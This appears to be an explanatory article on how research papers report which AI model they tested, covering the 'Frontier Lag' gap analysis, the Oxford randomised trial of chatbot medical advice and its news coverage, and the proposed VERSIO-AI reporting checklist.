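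When a paper mentioned only "ChatGPT", Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it meant GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. This assumption affected the main model in 1,897 papers. The full text of 189 of these named the actual model, which showed that the assumption had made the gap too large in 119 and made no difference in the other 70. Leaving out every paper that mentions ChatGPT without a version reduces the median gap to 7.49 points.

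#### The weaker-sibling figure

Across 4,014 papers, the median gap between the tested model and a stronger sibling was 12.63 ECI points. The calculation included only papers whose tested model had a sibling with a higher ECI score, released within 90 days of it and available by the test date. Because this selection made every gap positive, the median can't show that researchers tend to pick weaker models.

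Most of the figure also comes from a single pair of models. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger sibling was GPT-4, and the data listed their release dates as exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's date for GPT-4 is a day earlier, which puts the pair just outside the 90-day limit. Correcting that date cuts the median to 8.54 points. On Artificial Analysis' index, the median sibling gap is zero.

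#### Negative conclusions

Gringras and Salahshoor did not find clear evidence that papers reporting AI failures used especially weak models, although they had expected to. After they adjusted for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller for papers with negative conclusions than for papers with positive ones (95% interval: 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger). This evidence gives readers no reason to check the model only when they dislike the conclusion.

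A finding isn't necessarily wrong because the model tested was far behind the best one, either. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't tell which results would change with a newer model. An older model may also be the right one to test. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos used the free ChatGPT-3.5 in March 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out. That was a reasonable way to study what health workers could use for free, but the results can't show what the best AI of 2024 could have done for them.

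### Why the losses can't simply be multiplied

A test can be restrictive in several ways at once, and Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how the losses might build up. Suppose nine features of a test, such as the model's tier, its reasoning and its tools, each leave it with 90% of the performance it would otherwise have. Multiplying them gives

0.9⁹ = 0.39,

so only 39% remains. If each one leaves 95%, the result is 63%.

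Gringras and Salahshoor then apply the method to SWE-bench Verified, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8%. They calculate that nine downgrades would reduce it to 9.9%, about 12% of the original score, but nobody measured that result. Three of the nine losses come from published scores on the benchmark, and they estimated the other six from the nearest comparisons they could find.

Even the three measured losses mix different causes. The "reasoning" loss compares Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4, so some of it comes from the model's age. The "scaffold" loss, which leaves only 53%, also includes a change of model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose this and present the calculation as an illustration.

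Multiplication also assumes that each restriction removes the same proportion of solved tasks whether or not other restrictions apply. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks with both tools and reasoning, and 72 if the tester switches off either one. Each restriction alone leaves 90% of the solved tasks, so multiplication predicts about 65 with both switched off. But each restriction may remove the same eight tasks, because those tasks need both tools and reasoning. If the other 72 need neither, the model still solves them all with both switched off.

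The true result can also be worse than the prediction. Perhaps the model needs tools or reasoning for 20 of those 72 tasks, and either one is enough. Switching off both then leaves only 52. The only way to find the true result is to test the combination. A reader who learns that a study used a small model without tools should suspect a large loss, but can't calculate it by multiplying figures from other studies.

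### The Oxford trial of health advice

The questions are especially useful for a trial that many news outlets covered in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark articles.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each scenario should consider. The team then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to four groups. Three groups each had a different model to consult, and the fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or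 a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

| Question | Answer for the Oxford trial |
|---|---|
| Which model? | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ |
| When? | 21 August to 14 October 2024 |
| Which settings? | The API, through the researchers' own chat page, with as many messages as people wanted |
| Against whom? | People using their usual sources |
| How far can the conclusion go? | To people role-playing ten fairly common conditions with these three models |

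When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right response about as often as the people with a model, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a model named one, about 47% of the control group did.

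#### What the headlines made of it

The trial could have produced two opposite headlines. "AI identifies the right condition in 95% of cases" would have been close to the data, although an answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the four doctors' combined list. News outlets mostly ran the opposite headline, such as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The University of Oxford's own press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), blamed the models' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information.

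There is some support for that, since only 34% of the conditions the models suggested in conversation were on the doctors' lists. But the low success rates in the news were for people's final answers, and the models had mentioned at least one relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. The success rate fell from 95% to about 69% when a person described the problem, and then to about a third when that person chose an answer.

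The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out important information, and in seven of those the person added symptoms later. Two people with the same scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. One described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and got a suggestion to rest in a dark room. The other added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst they had ever had, and got advice to go to hospital. A doctor would probably have asked the first person how quickly the pain began.

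#### The objection that the models were old

Axios reported that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, pointed out that the study covered only three models. By the time the study came out in *Nature Medicine*, ChatGPT had switched to GPT-5.2. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current models were significantly better at health questions and that the company had retired its model from the study.

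The models were old because of publication delay, not because the researchers chose poorly. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4o was only about a point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models available when the trial began. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out during the trial. Bean and colleagues released a preprint in April 2025, six months after they finished collecting data, and the journal version followed ten months later.

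This trial also shows that a wrong test date can distort the gap estimated in *Frontier Lag*. If the trial's paper hadn't stated its dates, the 180-day rule would have placed the test in mid-August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, and the estimated gap would have been about 21 points instead of roughly one.

Roose's objection is a good reason not to apply the trial's percentages to the chatbots of 2026. Bean and colleagues themselves describe their results as a lower bound, because newer or specialised models would probably do better on medical benchmarks. But they say it is unclear whether those gains would reach real users.

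#### The reply that the failure lay in the interaction

Ehud Reiter, who writes about evaluating language technology, defends the trial's lasting value. Reiter, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, argues that nobody should care which of two obsolete models scored higher, but that a failure shared by all three may reveal a general problem. Here, all three had the medical knowledge and people still couldn't get the benefit of it. (Reiter quotes figures of about 0.4 to 0.5 as the users' success rates. They are the average number of relevant conditions per answer, so they make the users look more successful than they were.)

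*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. A test that starts with a complete written scenario leaves out the work of getting that history from the patient.

The reply is strongest for naming conditions. Models that already succeed at this 95% of the time have little room to improve through better medical knowledge, so a newer model would have to be better at conversation. It may well be, since The Star reports OpenAI data suggesting that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely as the earlier version to ask a follow-up question. That could help when people leave out symptoms, but they would also have to recognise the right suggestion.

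The reply is weaker for choosing what to do, because the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time. Better medical judgement could have helped there even if the conversations had gone no better. Reiter also accepts that newer models might do well on the whole task, but says anyone who claims they do needs solid experimental data.

#### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models and human participants. The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

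The closest evidence comes from tests of a newer product and newer models. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in more than half of clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to the emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if family or friends had played down the symptoms.

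That result depends partly on the test's format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave 17 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models averaged 63.6% accuracy with exam-style instructions and 70.1% with messages written as a patient might write them. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region.

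Patient-style messages are more realistic than exam questions, but they can't replace patients. Bean and colleagues also ran their trial with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. Their results also didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard, so the simulation couldn't show where people would need help.

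A proper repeat would again assign people at random to a current chatbot or to their usual sources. It would need new scenarios, because the originals are now public and models may have seen them in training. With 600 answers in each group, as in the original, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points.

Until someone does this, the trial supports a narrower claim than most of the headlines made. It found that in autumn 2024, British adults role-playing patients chose the right care no more often with any of three language models than with their usual sources, and were worse at naming relevant conditions with the models.

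### A reporting checklist for authors

Readers can't answer the five questions if authors don't publish the details, so Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the model's exact version, how and when the researchers used it, and why they chose that member of the model family. It also covers reasoning, tools, scaffold, prompts, the number of runs and any comparison with people or other systems. The last item is whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

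They want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items:

- the exact model version
- the kind of capability the paper claims to describe, such as that of the best AI or of models in everyday use
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option

This would take about two sentences, such as these about an invented model: "We tested heron-2-mini-2026-09, a low-cost model of the kind that clinics use in symptom checkers. Reasoning was off." The same test would fail the second item if the authors presented it as a study of the best available AI.

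*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) comes close to this standard. It tests Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and explains that these cheaper, faster models were chosen because symptom-checking services are most likely to use them. It limits its findings to the models most likely to deal with patients. But it also calls all three "state-of-the-art", which could lead a hurried reader to think it tested the strongest models.

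VERSIO-AI overlaps with existing guidelines more than Gringras and Salahshoor suggest. They say the model version and test date are outside the scope of TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical studies of language models. But the copy of TRIPOD-LLM that accompanies *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) includes items for the model's name and version, and for the dates when researchers used closed models. VERSIO-AI's clearest additions are reasoning effort, the choice of model within a family and the kind of capability claimed.

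The three compulsory items also leave out the test date, even though missing dates are the main reason the size of the gap in *Frontier Lag* is so uncertain. A separate specification for VERSIO-AI requires the test date and the model version, but not the other two items. Gringras and Salahshoor say they haven't yet reconciled the two rules.

A checklist can reveal that information is missing, but not whether that information would have changed the result. It also can't detect a badly worded prompt, because authors can describe a bad prompt as fully as a good one. A paper could meet every item and still use a faulty answer key. The checklist also doesn't require a newer model or a test with real users.

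When a paper gives no test date, readers can still narrow it down to the period between the model's release and the paper's submission. Many journals print the submission date. If the paper calls the model only "ChatGPT", readers also have to guess the release date.
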